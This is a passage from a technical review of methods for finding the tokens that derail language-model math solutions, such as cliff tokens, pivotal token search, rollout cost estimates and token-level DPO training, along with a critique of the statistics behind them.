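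Both results come from small samples. The Llama result covers 21 trajectories, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.23 to 0.50. The Qwen3-4B result covers only four, with an interval of −0.08 to 0.13. Wrong trajectories contained cliffs in 19 combinations of model and problem set. The new samples did better before the cliff in all 19, but the interval excluded zero in only 10, none of which involved Qwen3-8B.

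Averaging the results over all trajectories with a cliff, both right and wrong, shows the difference between models more clearly. The table below compares this average with the share of cliffs that are probably due to chance, estimated earlier from the number of deterministic tokens among the cliffs.

| Model | Trajectories with a cliff | Average drop in new samples | Estimated share of chance cliffs |
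|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 0.08 | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 0.10 | 60% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39 | 0.13 | 58% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58 | 0.15 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 0.26 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56 | 0.24 | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69 | 0.26 | 12% |

The new drops are smallest in the models with the most estimated chance cliffs, and the models are in nearly the same order in both columns. Because the drops come from new rollouts and the estimates come from token probabilities, their agreement makes it more likely that sampling error produced many of the Qwen3 and Gemma cliffs and that most of the Llama cliffs are real.

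Pass@64 from before the cliff was 1.0 for every model and problem set, and Ko and colleagues conclude that the model can solve these problems once the cliff token is removed. But the definition of a cliff nearly guarantees that score. A token counts as a cliff only if the ratio before it is at least 0.18, and a prefix with that success probability would fail all 64 attempts about three times in a million. Even if the true probability were only 0.09, at least one attempt would succeed 99.8% of the time.

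The selection rule does not determine pass@64 after the cliff in this way; those values ranged from 0.67 to 1.00 and averaged 0.86. The first cliff token made failure more likely, but in most of these wrong trajectories the model could still find the correct answer within 64 attempts after writing that token.

A third intervention is to replace the original token with a particular alternative. Ko and colleagues did this for the 17 sampled-off cliffs of Qwen3-8B, replacing the sampled token with the greedy one. The success ratio rose in 15 cases, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in one. Most of these increases were expected, because the alternatives to a harmful token have a higher success ratio on average, and the greedy token often makes up a large part of that average. The greedy token can still be a bad choice, as the GPT-4o example with "negative" and "product" showed.

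### Why cliff tokens beat critical tokens

*Cliff Tokens* also compares the two selection rules on the same wrong trajectories. Ko and colleagues redrew from before either the first cliff token or the critical token, and counted how many of 64 completions were correct. Redrawing from before the cliff token had a higher success rate in 18 of 19 combinations of model and problem set. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the success rate was 43% from before the cliff token and 12% from before the critical token.

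They scored a trajectory as 0 if it had no token of the required type. This mostly lowers the cliff rule's score, since nearly every wrong trajectory has a critical token but many have no cliff. That is why the Llama figure is 43% here but 60% among trajectories with a cliff. They left out two combinations in which no wrong trajectory had a cliff. Scoring the cliff rule as 0 in those too would make the result 18 of 21, although redrawing before the critical token succeeded less than 1% of the time in both.

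The two definitions almost guarantee this outcome. Every ratio after a critical token is below 5%, so no later token can lower the ratio by 0.18, and the first cliff must be the critical token or an earlier one. The ratio before a cliff is at least 0.18, while the ratio before a critical token can be as low as 1/64. If a trajectory has both, redrawing before the critical token can do better than redrawing before the first cliff only if the ratio recovered after an earlier cliff, apart from sampling error.

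In the worked example, redrawing from just before token 4 gives a 59% success rate, and redrawing from just before token 8 gives 5%. Both numbers were already on the curve, so the experiment would only confirm them. Ko and colleagues take the result as support for their view that the cliff token is the trigger. But the order of the two tokens follows from the definitions, and the recovery rates do not show which one caused the failure. By the same standard, the best token to delete in the worked example would be the second, because 64% of rollouts from just before it succeed.

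### Replacing a token or starting again

A more useful comparison is with a completely new solution, which would succeed 62.5% of the time in the worked example. That is better than redrawing token 4 (59%) or forbidding token 8 (47%), but worse than forbidding token 4 (75%). Which approach succeeds most often does not follow from the definitions, so an experiment can be informative.

Shi and colleagues ran such an experiment on 100 wrong solutions that Llama-3.1-8B had written to GSM8K problems. They found the critical tokens by testing every position, replaced them with alternatives and let the model continue. These continuations had clearly higher pass@k than new solutions sampled from the question.

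In one of their examples, 7,000 of the 10,000 spectators at a basketball match are men, and the rest include five times as many children as women. The model first generated a plan to find "the number of women", then counted all 3,000 remaining spectators as women and got 15,000 children. Replacing the word for women with "remaining" led to a plan to find the number of remaining spectators first, and the model then correctly divided the 3,000 into 500 women and 2,500 children. The original plan was reasonable, because the solution does require the number of women, but this model tended to carry it out badly.

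Two things may explain why replacing the token works better than sampling new solutions from the question. The chosen position may help, because the model keeps a sound beginning and avoids a token that usually leads to failure. Trying several different tokens also forces the continuations to differ, whereas new solutions may repeat the same mistake. Forcing the same variety at another position could separate the effect of position from the effect of variety.

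The method also needs the correct answer to find the token, so it cannot repair a solution to a problem whose answer is unknown. Shi and colleagues therefore built a second procedure that doesn't need the answer. They reword the question, place the original solution after it, and look for positions where the model's most probable token no longer matches the one in the solution. They then try ten tokens at the chosen position, for the original question and its rewordings, and keep the answer on which the versions agree most often.

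Here they included a comparison with random tokens:

| | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 77.4% | 31.0% |
| Full procedure at a random token | 82.1% | 42.1% |
| Full procedure at the chosen token | 88.2% | 50.0% |

The random tokens alone produce 43% of the improvement on GSM8K and 59% on MATH500. Much of the improvement therefore comes from trying many continuations and comparing their answers, regardless of where the model branches off. The choice of token adds another six to eight percentage points.

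Even that remainder may overstate how well the procedure finds harmful tokens. Most tokens in a solution are nearly certain, so a random position will often be the middle of a word or a number the model is copying, where there are few sensible alternatives. Rewording the question tends to pick out positions where several tokens were plausible, and branching there may help even if the original token was harmless.

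### A better control

A fairer test would match each selected token with an unselected one from another wrong trajectory. The two tokens should have about the same ratio before them, probability, and position in the solution. The researcher would then sample new completions with each token kept and with each token redrawn.

Redrawing the token should succeed equally often at the selected and matched positions, because the success rate before the token is the same at both. Keeping the original token could give different results. If the success rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 after the selected tokens but stays at 0.6 after their matches, the selected tokens do harm. If it stays near 0.6 after both, the selection rule has only found good places to restart.

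Matching on the ratio would also make the comparison between cliff tokens and critical tokens fairer. A researcher could use only critical tokens with a ratio of at least 0.18 before them. But many of these would also be cliffs, leaving few trajectories in which the two rules disagree.

Forbidding a token adds little to such a test, because the equation already gives the result once a researcher has new estimates of the ratio before and after the token. A mismatch would point to a software error or a difference in the sampling settings. To learn something else, the researcher has to measure something the equation doesn't determine, such as the effect of one specific replacement or of text the model would hardly ever write itself.

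### Adding doubt after a mistake

The model would almost never have produced the inserted text at that point, so that text has almost no weight in the average that gives the success probability. The success rate after an insertion can therefore be much higher or lower than the rate without it.

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested whether expressions of doubt help a model recover from a mistake. Four open models solved GSM8K and MATH problems and rated their confidence after each step, with one percentage for the step and another for the solution so far. Theron kept problems that a model solved in some attempts but not others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each solution. On a set of solutions with known errors, it had found the exact step in 85 of 100 cases.

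The models' confidence ratings did not reveal their mistakes, averaging 95% to 99.9% at the first wrong step. Theron then cut the solutions off after that step and either changed both ratings to 95% or 10%, or left them unchanged and added the sentence "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", where k is the step's number. As a check, Theron also changed the ratings after correct steps in other solutions. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

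| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, original ratings | 21.4% | 13.4% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| Wrong step, ratings of 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Wrong step, ratings of 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| Wrong step, "Wait" sentence | 37.0% | 35.2% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| Correct step, ratings of 95% | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| Correct step, ratings of 10% | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |

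Low ratings helped every model recover, even though they did not identify the error. The ratings of 95% have the same form, so the benefit comes from the expressed doubt rather than the interruption. The "Wait" sentence helped more than the low ratings. When a model writes "wait" by itself, its solution is often already going wrong, which makes the word's own effect hard to measure. Inserting the word into otherwise identical solutions separates its effect from the state of the solution.

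In a second version, Theron also told the models to re-examine their earlier steps whenever the second rating fell below 50%. With ratings of 10%, recovery rose to 38.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, 32.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 38.5% for Phi-4, but only 9.4% for Mistral-7B.

In the bottom two rows, low ratings after a correct step led the models to abandon sound reasoning, and Phi-4 lost 18 percentage points. Whether to insert doubt therefore depends on how reliably one can find the mistakes. Theron calculates that, without the extra instruction, Qwen2.5-7B benefits only if at least 36% of the flagged steps are wrong, and Mistral-7B only if at least 67% are. The "Wait" sentence helped more, but Theron did not test it after correct steps, where it may also do more harm.

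Unlike redrawing and forbidding, which remove the chosen token, these experiments leave the mistake in the text. They show that the model can often recover from a wrong step, and that a few words can make recovery much more likely. They do not test pivotal tokens, because Theron chose the positions by looking for errors, not by running rollouts. The effect could differ at a pivotal token that starts a valid method, where there is no error to find.

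### Training Phi-4 on pivotal tokens

Researchers can also train a model to choose a different token in the first place. For Phi-4, Abdin and colleagues used their pairs of good and bad tokens as DPO examples, with the question and the solution before the token as the prompt.

DPO was applied to single tokens because DPO on whole solutions rewards every token in a successful solution. In the GPT-4o example, this would have strongly reinforced the harmful token "(a)", because the model had given it a very low probability. The many other improbable but harmless tokens would have added noise.

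Phi-4 went through this stage first and then a second DPO stage, in which GPT-4o compared full answers. The report gives scores for each stage alone and for both together:

| Benchmark | Before DPO | Pivotal tokens only | Second stage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
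| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 80.8 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

The clearest result is on MATH, where the pivotal-token stage raised the score by 3.4 points and the second stage alone raised it by only 0.5. On GPQA, each stage helped, and using both helped more. The second stage did better on ArenaHard, where a GPT-4 model also judges the answers.

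Training on pivotal tokens was therefore useful, but the results do not show how much the choice of tokens contributed, because the two stages used different questions, numbers of examples and ways of judging an answer. The first stage also included a small amount of data on safety and on declining to answer. To isolate the effect of token choice, the same questions would have to be used for training with pairs of whole solutions, or with pairs of tokens from other positions.

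### Training on each type of cliff

*Cliff Tokens* applies the same idea in a method called Cliff-DPO and compares the three types of cliff. Ko and colleagues searched for cliffs in solutions to the 7,473 GSM8K training problems. At each cliff, they ran 64 rollouts for each of the ten most probable tokens and paired every token that did not cause a cliff with the one that did. They then trained three models on each type separately.

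The types supplied different amounts of data. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, had 12 times as many sampled-off pairs as deterministic ones. The training was therefore repeated with equal amounts of each type, and the table gives the resulting accuracy on GSM8K test problems.

| Trained on | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cliffs | 82.2% | 39.3% | 61.5% |
| Deterministic cliffs | 82.1% | 41.5% | 63.7% |
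| Uncertain cliffs, all | 84.6% | 44.5% | 66.8% |
| Uncertain cliffs, equal amount | 83.0% | 40.7% | 64.5% |
| Sampled-off cliffs, all | 83.1% | 45.6% | 66.8% |
| Sampled-off cliffs, equal amount | 83.0% | 40.2% | 64.0% |

Uncertain and sampled-off cliffs gave better results than deterministic cliffs for every model when all the data was used. When each type had the same amount of data, the advantage shrank to less than one point for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-0.6B and reversed for Llama-3.2-1B, so much of the difference between the types comes from the amount of data.

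On GSM8K, Cliff-DPO's best single type came within about half a point of cDPO, the training method of Lin and colleagues, or slightly exceeded it, while training on 150 to 400 times fewer tokens. That token count excludes the rollouts needed to find the cliffs.

Ko and colleagues argue that models are so certain of deterministic cliff tokens that training can't change those tokens' probability much. To support this, they measured how likely the trained models were to write the cliff token at cliffs in other problems. Training on deterministic cliffs lowered the probability of deterministic cliff tokens by at most 0.06 percentage points, from an average of 99.9%. The drop was up to 4.99 points for uncertain cliff tokens after training on uncertain cliffs, and up to 2.72 points for sampled-off tokens after training on sampled-off cliffs.

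Changes in percentage points make the deterministic cliffs look more resistant to training than they were. In Qwen3-0.6B, which had the largest change for both types of cliff, training raised the combined probability of the other tokens at a deterministic cliff by 0.06 points from about 0.1%, an increase of roughly half. At uncertain cliffs, that probability rose from 37% to 42%, an increase of about an eighth. Even after training, the model would still write the same token at a deterministic cliff almost every time.

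The gains from sampled-off cliffs are harder to explain. Ko and colleagues tested the trained models on GSM8K with greedy decoding. A sampled-off cliff token is by definition not the greedy choice, so the model would not have written it in this test even before training. Making that token less likely cannot directly improve a greedy solution, yet the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B rose by 6.3 points.

The training must have changed the model's choices at other positions too. The probabilities support this. Training Llama-3.2-1B on sampled-off cliffs lowered the probability of uncertain cliff tokens by 6.61 points, more than twice as much as training on uncertain cliffs did. The model may have learned a general preference for tokens that lead to correct answers. It might have learned much the same from pairs of good and bad tokens at positions without a cliff, but neither Ko and colleagues nor Abdin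 and colleagues report training on such pairs.

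## What does the method cost, and can fewer rollouts do the job?

At 64 rollouts per prefix, the full curve for a 20,000-token solution takes about 13 billion generated tokens. The total is this high because it grows with the square of the solution's length. Researchers can avoid generating most of these tokens by testing fewer positions, reusing rollouts or smoothing the results, but each of these methods can hide or blur some of the drops they want to find.

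### The cost of a full curve

Suppose a trajectory has T tokens and its rollouts end at about the same total length. A rollout that starts after token t has T − t tokens left to write, so N rollouts from there generate N × (T − t) tokens. Adding this up over every token gives

total = N × T × (T − 1) / 2, or about N × T² / 2

In other words, the curve needs N × T rollouts, and the average rollout covers half the trajectory.

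Ko and colleagues also derive this formula. Lin and colleagues report an average of 581,425 extra tokens per GSM8K solution and 7,613,942 per MATH solution. Setting these averages equal to 32 × T² gives plausible solution lengths of about 135 and 490 tokens. The typical solution was probably a little shorter, because squaring gives long solutions more weight in the average.

| Length of trajectory | Rollouts | Generated tokens |
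|---|---|---|
| 135 | 8,640 | 0.6 million |
| 300 | 19,200 | 2.9 million |
| 490 | 31,360 | 7.7 million |
| 2,000 | 128,000 | 128 million |
| 20,000 | 1.28 million | 12.8 billion |

The last row is realistic for models that reason at length. In *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026), a study of how to make sampling from reasoning models cheaper, correct rollouts reached an answer after 5,575 tokens on average and incorrect ones after 16,128. By the formula, a curve for a solution of the second length costs more than eight times as much as one for a solution of the first. Wrong trajectories, the ones researchers want to explain, are therefore often the most expensive to test. (The formula somewhat overstates their cost, since rollouts that go on to succeed tend to end sooner.)

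*Cliff Tokens* reports its costs in hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory:

| Problem set | Trajectories | GPU-hours | Per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1K | 700 | 392 | 34 minutes |
| MATH500 | 700 | 2,087 | 3.0 hours |
| AIME 2025 | 210 | 1,568 | 7.5 hours |
| All | 1,610 | 4,047 | 2.5 hours |

The total is about three weeks of continuous computation on the eight GPUs that Ko and colleagues ran in parallel, which is why they tested only 100 problems each from GSM1K and MATH500. The AIME trajectories would have taken more compute if the team had not limited each rollout to 4,096 tokens and stopped testing once a solution seemed unrecoverable.

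These averages cover models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model needs nearly nine times as much arithmetic per token as an 8-billion-parameter one, which helps explain why most of the evidence comes from small models and short solutions.

### Splitting the trajectory

Pivotal Token Search, the method that Abdin and colleagues used for Phi-4, tests more positions only where the success probability seems to have changed:

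1. Estimate the success probability at both ends of a segment, starting with the whole trajectory.
2. If the two estimates differ by less than a chosen gap, leave the segment alone.
3. Otherwise, split the segment in two and repeat the procedure on each part.
4. If a segment is a single token and its ends differ by at least the gap, record that token as pivotal.

The program stores every estimate, so it never tests the same prefix twice. With a gap of 0.2, the search runs as follows on the worked example, where 40 of 64 rollouts succeed from the question and none succeed after token 10.

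| Tokens in segment | Correct rollouts at its ends | Change in ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 40 → 0 | 0.625 | Split after token 5 |
| 1–5 | 40 → 15 | 0.391 | Split after token 2 |
| 1–2 | 40 → 39 | 0.016 | Stop |
| 3–5 | 39 → 15 | 0.375 | Split after token 3 |
| 3 | 39 → 38 | 0.016 | Stop |
| 4–5 | 38 → 15 | 0.359 | Split after token 4 |
| 4 | 38 → 14 | 0.375 | Pivotal |
| 5 | 14 → 15 | 0.016 | Stop |
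| 6–10 | 15 → 0 | 0.234 | Split after token 7 |
| 6–7 | 15 → 3 | 0.188 | Stop |
| 8–10 | 3 → 0 | 0.047 | Stop |

The search finds token 4 after testing seven of the 11 prefixes, and generates 29% fewer tokens than a full curve. The reduction is much larger on long trajectories, because doubling the length adds only one split. If a single token causes the whole loss, the search tests about 11 prefixes for a 300-token solution and 17 for a 20,000-token one. For the longer solution, it generates at most 22 million tokens instead of 12.8 billion.

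The search can miss a fall in the success ratio that is followed by a recovery. Suppose 14 rollouts had succeeded after token 1 instead of 41. Token 1 would then lower the ratio by 0.41 and token 2 would raise it by 0.39, so both would be pivotal. But the search compares only the ends of that segment, where 40 and 39 rollouts succeed, so it never tests the prefix between them. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the search is certain to find every pivotal token only if the success probability moves almost entirely in one direction, which it doesn't do in many measured curves.

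Their claim that the search finds only pivotal tokens is true of exact probabilities but not of estimates. If the rollouts at one split point do unusually badly by chance, the program reuses the low estimate in every later comparison at that point. The search can then close in on the point from both sides and report a false fall at one token and a false rise at the next. But it makes far fewer comparisons than a full curve, so it has fewer chances to make such errors.

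Luo and colleagues' earlier search for the first wrong step also repeatedly halves the solution, but it runs eight rollouts from the midpoint and continues in the second half if any succeeds, or in the first half if none does. A solution of M steps takes about log₂ M tests instead of M, so 16 steps take four tests instead of 16. In the worked example, the search would need only three prefixes to reach token 8, the critical token under Lin and colleagues' rule.

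But one unlucky test sends the search into the wrong half for good. If the true success probability at the midpoint is 0.3, all eight rollouts fail about 6% of the time, and if it is 0.05, they fail 66% of the time. When Luo and colleagues describe the search, they assume that such errors do not happen, though they list noisy labels among its limitations. With the same compute, their full system produced 15 million step labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. Part of this 75-fold gain comes from storing rollouts and searching them in turn, so it does not measure the saving on a single solution.

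### Testing every few tokens

A simpler approach is to test at regular intervals, such as every fourth token, which takes about a quarter of the rollouts. *Cliff Tokens* checks what this would miss. Ko and colleagues divided their trajectories into chunks and flagged a chunk if the ratio fell by more than the cliff threshold from its start to its end. They then measured recall, the share of the 709 cliff tokens that lay in flagged chunks, and precision, the share of flagged chunks that contained a cliff token.

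| Tokens per chunk | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.7% | 60.2% |
| 8 | 37.9% | 60.8% |
| 16 | 35.9% | 62.1% |
| 32 | 34.5% | 62.3% |

Even chunks of four tokens miss most of the cliffs. Ko and colleagues explain that a recovery within the same chunk can cancel a sharp drop. But a model can rarely notice and correct a mistake within three tokens, so real recoveries probably don't account for most of the missed cliffs. Sampling error seems a more likely explanation. One unlucky estimate can make the ratio appear to fall, but the ratio will usually return to normal at the next token, and a test with wider spacing will usually skip the unlucky estimate.

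About 294 of the 709 cliffs were probably due to chance, judging by the number of deterministic tokens among them. If the chunks missed all of those, they caught about 70% of the remaining cliffs at four tokens per chunk and 59% at 32. Wide spacing looks much better by these rough upper estimates than by the published recall. Going from four tokens to 32 lowers recall in the table by only six points and cuts the number of rollouts by another factor of eight.

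Some of the unmatched chunks contain real losses, because the ratio can fall by 0.3 over 32 tokens without any single token being responsible. The test cannot show where in the chunk the loss occurred. The estimates in *TPPO* have the same limit because they come from fixed fractions of a solution. The change between two test points is the sum of the changes at all the tokens between them, so it does not show whether any particular token helped or harmed.

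*EntroCoT* (2026), a method for filtering training data, reduces computation by testing only at the ends of segments and by using a lightweight model for the rollouts. A larger teacher model wrote the solutions, so the ratio measures the lightweight model's chance of finishing them correctly rather than the teacher's. That may be good enough to filter out weak solutions, but it cannot explain why the teacher failed.

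### Stopping when every rollout fails

Ko and colleagues stop testing a trajectory after 20 consecutive tokens with a ratio of 0. The rollouts this avoids are the shortest ones, so it saves a smaller share of the generated tokens than of the rollouts. If a fraction f of the trajectory lies before the stopping point, stopping there saves (1 − f)² of the tokens. Stopping halfway saves a quarter of them, and stopping after the first tenth saves 81%.

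The risk is that the solution recovers later, but the rollouts already include the model's chances of correcting itself, because any of them could have contained the same correction. Twenty estimates of zero, each from 64 rollouts, suggest a success probability below about 0.25%. The success probability doesn't rise or fall on average along a trajectory sampled from the same policy, so the chance that it ever climbs from v to a higher level c is at most v / c. A cliff requires a success ratio of at least 0.18 before it, so the chance of missing a later cliff is at most 0.0025 / 0.18, or about 1.4%.

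This reassurance fails if the rollouts are too short, which can happen on AIME problems, where the limit is 4,096 tokens. If a problem takes the model 6,000 tokens to solve, every early rollout will hit the limit before reaching an answer, and the program will stop analyzing the trajectory after 20 tokens even though the model may be doing well. For long solutions, it would be safer to stop only if the failed rollouts reached a wrong answer.

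### Reusing rollouts

Rollouts from one prefix can be reused for the next if they begin with the trajectory's next token. If the model gave token 4 a probability of 0.4, about 26 of the 64 rollouts from just before it will begin with token 4. These are fair samples of what happens after token 4, so a researcher could keep them and run only about 38 new ones.

Near-certain tokens need almost no new rollouts. Between 64% and 78% of the tokens in *Cliff Tokens* had a probability above 0.99, depending on the model. Under the study's top-p settings, sampling could not have picked any other token at those positions, so all 64 rollouts could carry over. This would save about two-thirds of the compute or more, and the measured drop at each of these tokens would be exactly 0, as it should be. Sampling error could then not produce any of the 207 deterministic cliffs.

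The drawback is that neighbouring ratios would share their errors. An unrepresentative set of rollouts would skew every ratio computed from it, so the curve would look smooth without being more accurate. A candidate token would still need fresh rollouts.

Abdin and colleagues take the good and bad tokens for their training pairs from rollouts that the search had already run. *TRACE* (2026), a method for training models that act as agents, reuses rollouts more fully. It keeps them all in one branching tree and estimates the success rate at each prefix from all the finished branches below it.

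Pooling rollouts from different prefixes can skew the estimates when some prefixes receive extra rollouts. In the worked example, 40 of 64 rollouts from the question succeed, and 14 of 64 succeed after token 4. Pooling them would give the question a success ratio of 54/128, or 0.42, instead of 0.625, because half the sample would come from one bad continuation. *TRACE* uses its estimates only to decide where to run more rollouts, so such an error does limited harm there. It would do much more harm in a search for pivotal tokens, where the ratios themselves are the result.

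### Spending more where the answer is uncertain

A program can start with a few rollouts and add more where they would be most useful, rather than run the same number everywhere. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) does this for steps in mathematical solutions, grouping the first rollouts by their style of reasoning and sampling further where the success rate is still uncertain. For agents, *TRACE* favours prefixes that are likely to lead to both successes and failures, while *FOCUS* (2026) picks the next continuation by how much it is expected to reduce the error of the estimates. *FOCUS* proves a link between the two rules' initial priorities, but its own rule also accounts for how many results each prefix already has.

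A small first sample can mislead. If a prefix's true success probability is 0.2, eight rollouts will all fail 17% of the time. The usual standard error is then 0, so a program that uses it to allocate further rollouts would never sample that prefix again.

### Smoothing the curve

Given only N rollouts from a single prefix, the fraction that succeed has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the success probability. A more precise estimate therefore has to use information from elsewhere, most obviously from neighbouring positions.

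In the worked example, the ratio is fairly steady from the question to token 3 and again from token 4 to token 6. Pooling the rollouts in each stretch gives 158 successes out of 256 and 41 out of 192, so the ratio falls from 0.617 to 0.214. The standard error of this drop is 0.042, compared with 0.080 for the drop measured from tokens 3 and 4 alone. Matching this precision without pooling would take about 3.6 times as many rollouts at those two positions. But the calculation assumes that the success probability is constant within each stretch and that the break is at token 4.

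Bigelow and colleagues developed this idea in *Forking Fast*, using 100 multiple-choice questions from tinyMMLU, a small version of MMLU. They sampled at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons at greater length. At each position, they drew 200 continuations for every next token with a probability of at least 5%. The whole dataset took 1.77 billion tokens, or about 9 million per question and model. A full curve for one 20,000-token solution would take seven times as many tokens as the whole dataset.

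Their method splits the curve into segments at its change points. Within each segment, it averages the answer counts at neighbouring positions, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It never averages across a change point, because that would turn a sudden jump into a slope. It uses held-out rollouts to choose both the number of change points and how widely to average.

They then applied the method to smaller samples and compared the results with the full data. They measured the error as the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions equal. The table shows how many times larger an unsmoothed sample would have to be to be as accurate as the smoothed one.

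| Samples per probable next token | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | DeepSeek, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The gain is largest when each position has few rollouts and the positions are close together, because there is more noise to remove and more neighbours to average. It nearly disappears at 100 rollouts per position, where the raw curve is already fairly accurate because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts.

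These are averages over whole curves, which are mostly flat. The method does less well near jumps, which matter most when looking for a pivotal token. Near the largest jumps, it was slightly worse than the raw data, perhaps because a big jump already stands out and smoothing only risks misplacing it. Wider spacing also increased the error near jumps. With 30 samples, it rose from 0.067 when testing every fourth token to 0.159 when testing every sixteenth. Even wider spacing barely changed the error because the test had already effectively missed the jump.

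Bigelow and colleagues put the overall saving at about 15-fold within segments and fourfold, the relevant figure here, if the jumps must stay equally accurate. Their method can't yet reliably measure the uncertainty in a particular drop. Its 90% intervals contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it, so they recommend ignoring the intervals. The software library they used, ruptures, can also replace a custom method of scoring breaks with its default without warning, which could affect attempts to repeat the work.

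### Blending each step with the next

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, use only one neighbour. They wanted better training labels for a verifier, a model that scores each step of a solution, and had eight rollouts per step. Their estimate is a weighted average of two ratios:

blended ratio = c × ratio after this step + (1 − c) × ratio after the next step

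The blended estimate is correct on average because the expected success probability after the next step equals the current one. It is also less noisy if the weight c suits how much the next step can change the outcome. The method tries several preset weights and keeps the plain ratio if none seems to help. Blending requires no extra sampling, and in a simulation, eight rollouts with it were about as precise as ten without it.

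Blending raised the accuracy of a verifier built on DeepSeekMath-7B from 23.6% to 25.8% when it chose the best of 32 solutions to MATH500 problems. It made no difference to the accuracy of a verifier built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which stayed at 29.0%.

Blending makes pivotal tokens harder to locate. The blended estimate is correct on average over all the next steps the model might write, but a researcher studying one wrong trajectory has only the step the model did write, which is more likely than usual to be a bad one. In the worked example, equal weights change the ratio before token 4 from 0.594 to 0.406, the average of 0.594 and 0.219. The single drop of 0.375 at token 4 then becomes a drop of 0.195 at token 3 and one of 0.180 at token 4, so token 3 wrongly gets more of the blame than token 4. A weight of 0.9 on the current ratio would distort the drops less but also remove less noise.

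Sun and colleagues also assume that the success probabilities after the possible next steps follow a bell curve, but just before a pivotal token they often do not. For example, if the model gave token 4 a probability of 0.4, the success probability is about 0.22 after that token and averages 0.84 after the others, perhaps with few values in between.

### A budget for one long solution

For a 20,000-token trajectory, a researcher could first use Pivotal Token Search to find one clear drop, which would take at most about 22 million generated tokens. Running 400 more rollouts from just before and 400 from just after that token would add at most 16 million and give a fresh estimate of the drop with a standard error of 0.035 or less. Together, the two steps would use about 0.3% as many tokens as the full curve.

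This is enough to establish that the named token lowered the model's chance of a correct answer, and by roughly how much. Another token in the solution may have been more harmful, though, because a larger drop may lie inside a segment whose ends happened to have matching success rates.

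## Can a cheaper signal replace the rollouts?

Several signals that take less compute than rollouts have helped researchers train models or repair solutions, but their developers have not shown that these signals pick the same tokens as a full curve of rollouts. Most save compute by using only the next-token probabilities in a finished solution. A model has to generate new text one token at a time, but it can compute these probabilities at every position of a finished text in a single forward pass. Scoring a whole solution this way takes little more compute than that pass.

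### Two copies of the model

Lin and colleagues use a signal they call contrastive estimation:

1. Sample 64 solutions to each training problem and sort them by whether the answer is correct.
2. Train one copy of the model, the positive model, on one randomly chosen correct solution per problem.
3. Train another copy, the negative model, on solutions with the most common wrong answers, taking enough answers to cover half of the wrong solutions. If three of ten wrong solutions share one answer, two share another and the rest all differ, the training set gets one solution for each of the two shared answers.
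4. Run both copies over a wrong solution and compare the probabilities they give to each token.

The score of token y_t combines its probability under the positive model, P⁺, with its probability under the negative model, P⁻:

log s_t = (1 + β) log P⁺(y_t) − β log P⁻(y_t) − log Z

The setting β controls how much the comparison counts, and Z makes the scores of all possible tokens at a position add up to one. Lin and colleagues set β to 1, so the score is P⁺ × (P⁺ / P⁻) / Z. A low score marks a likely critical token. Here is the calculation for the Mathilda example, with invented probabilities and only three possible tokens:

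| Token | P⁺ | P⁻ | P⁺ × (P⁺ / P⁻) | Score s | 1 − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "owed" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| "paid" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| "had" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The ratio P⁺ / P⁻ estimates how much a token changes the odds of success. If the two copies had learned the token frequencies in successful and failing runs exactly, "owed" would cut the odds to a third of their previous value. The copies can only approximate those frequencies, partly because the training sets leave out the rarer wrong answers.

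The score also includes P⁺ by itself, so any token to which the positive model assigns a low probability gets a low score. In the table, "had" leaves the odds of success unchanged, yet it scores almost as low as "owed". The method may therefore flag many unusual but harmless words.

### Using the scores in training

When DPO compares whole solutions, it weights every token in the wrong one equally. Lin and colleagues' cDPO multiplies each of those tokens' contributions by 1 − s, so "owed" counts almost fully, while a token to which both copies give a probability near 1 hardly counts. Tokens in the correct solution keep their usual weights.

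cDPO was tested on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-math-7B. Of the other methods, RPO performed best. It adds a term to DPO that keeps the correct solution probable.

| Average accuracy | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.0% | 30.1% |
| RPO | 75.4% | 32.3% |
| cDPO | 77.2% | 33.4% |

All three are base models from 2024. cDPO had the highest average on both sets, but its advantage over RPO varied. On GSM8K, it was 4.0 points for DeepSeek-math-7B but only 0.4 for Llama-3-8B. On MATH500, it was 0.2 points for the DeepSeek model, or one problem in 500.

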